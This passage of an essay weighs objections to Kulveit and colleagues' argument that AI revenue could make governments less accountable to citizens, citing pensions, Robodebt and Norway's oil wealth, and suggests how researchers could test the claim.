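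One objection is that democracies already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, whom politicians are afraid to upset because they vote. Kulveit's team could reply that pensions depend on taxes from people who still work, and that pensioners have never had to defend their interests in a country where hardly anyone's labour mattered.

Another objection, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that scenarios of this kind assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who are losing their jobs or influence can be expected to react, and they would still have years to vote for limits. The reply has to be that competition between countries and companies would put those who adopted such limits at too great a disadvantage, which is possible but needs its own evidence.

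Human participation is also a weaker safeguard than the argument suggests. Many officials worked on Robodebt, and some knew it was unlawful, but it continued for years. AI might even give people more power over institutions, for example by helping a benefit claimant write an appeal that would once have needed a lawyer.

Governments that get most of their revenue from oil have less need to tax their citizens, and many of them are not very accountable. But Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, whether a government stays accountable may depend heavily on the institutions its country starts with. That would be a reason to strengthen courts, unions and public audits before governments come to depend on AI revenue.

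Researchers could test Kulveit and colleagues' argument by comparing places that automate at different speeds. The argument would have stronger support if governments that came to rely less on wage taxes then became less likely to change a policy that most voters opposed, or if strikes stopped winning concessions in industries where AI had taken over the work. It would look weaker if governments that had automated much of their administration still lost elections, obeyed court rulings and paid for the services people wanted. Researchers would need to start collecting this data now, because without a record from before the change they couldn't tell whether anything had been lost.
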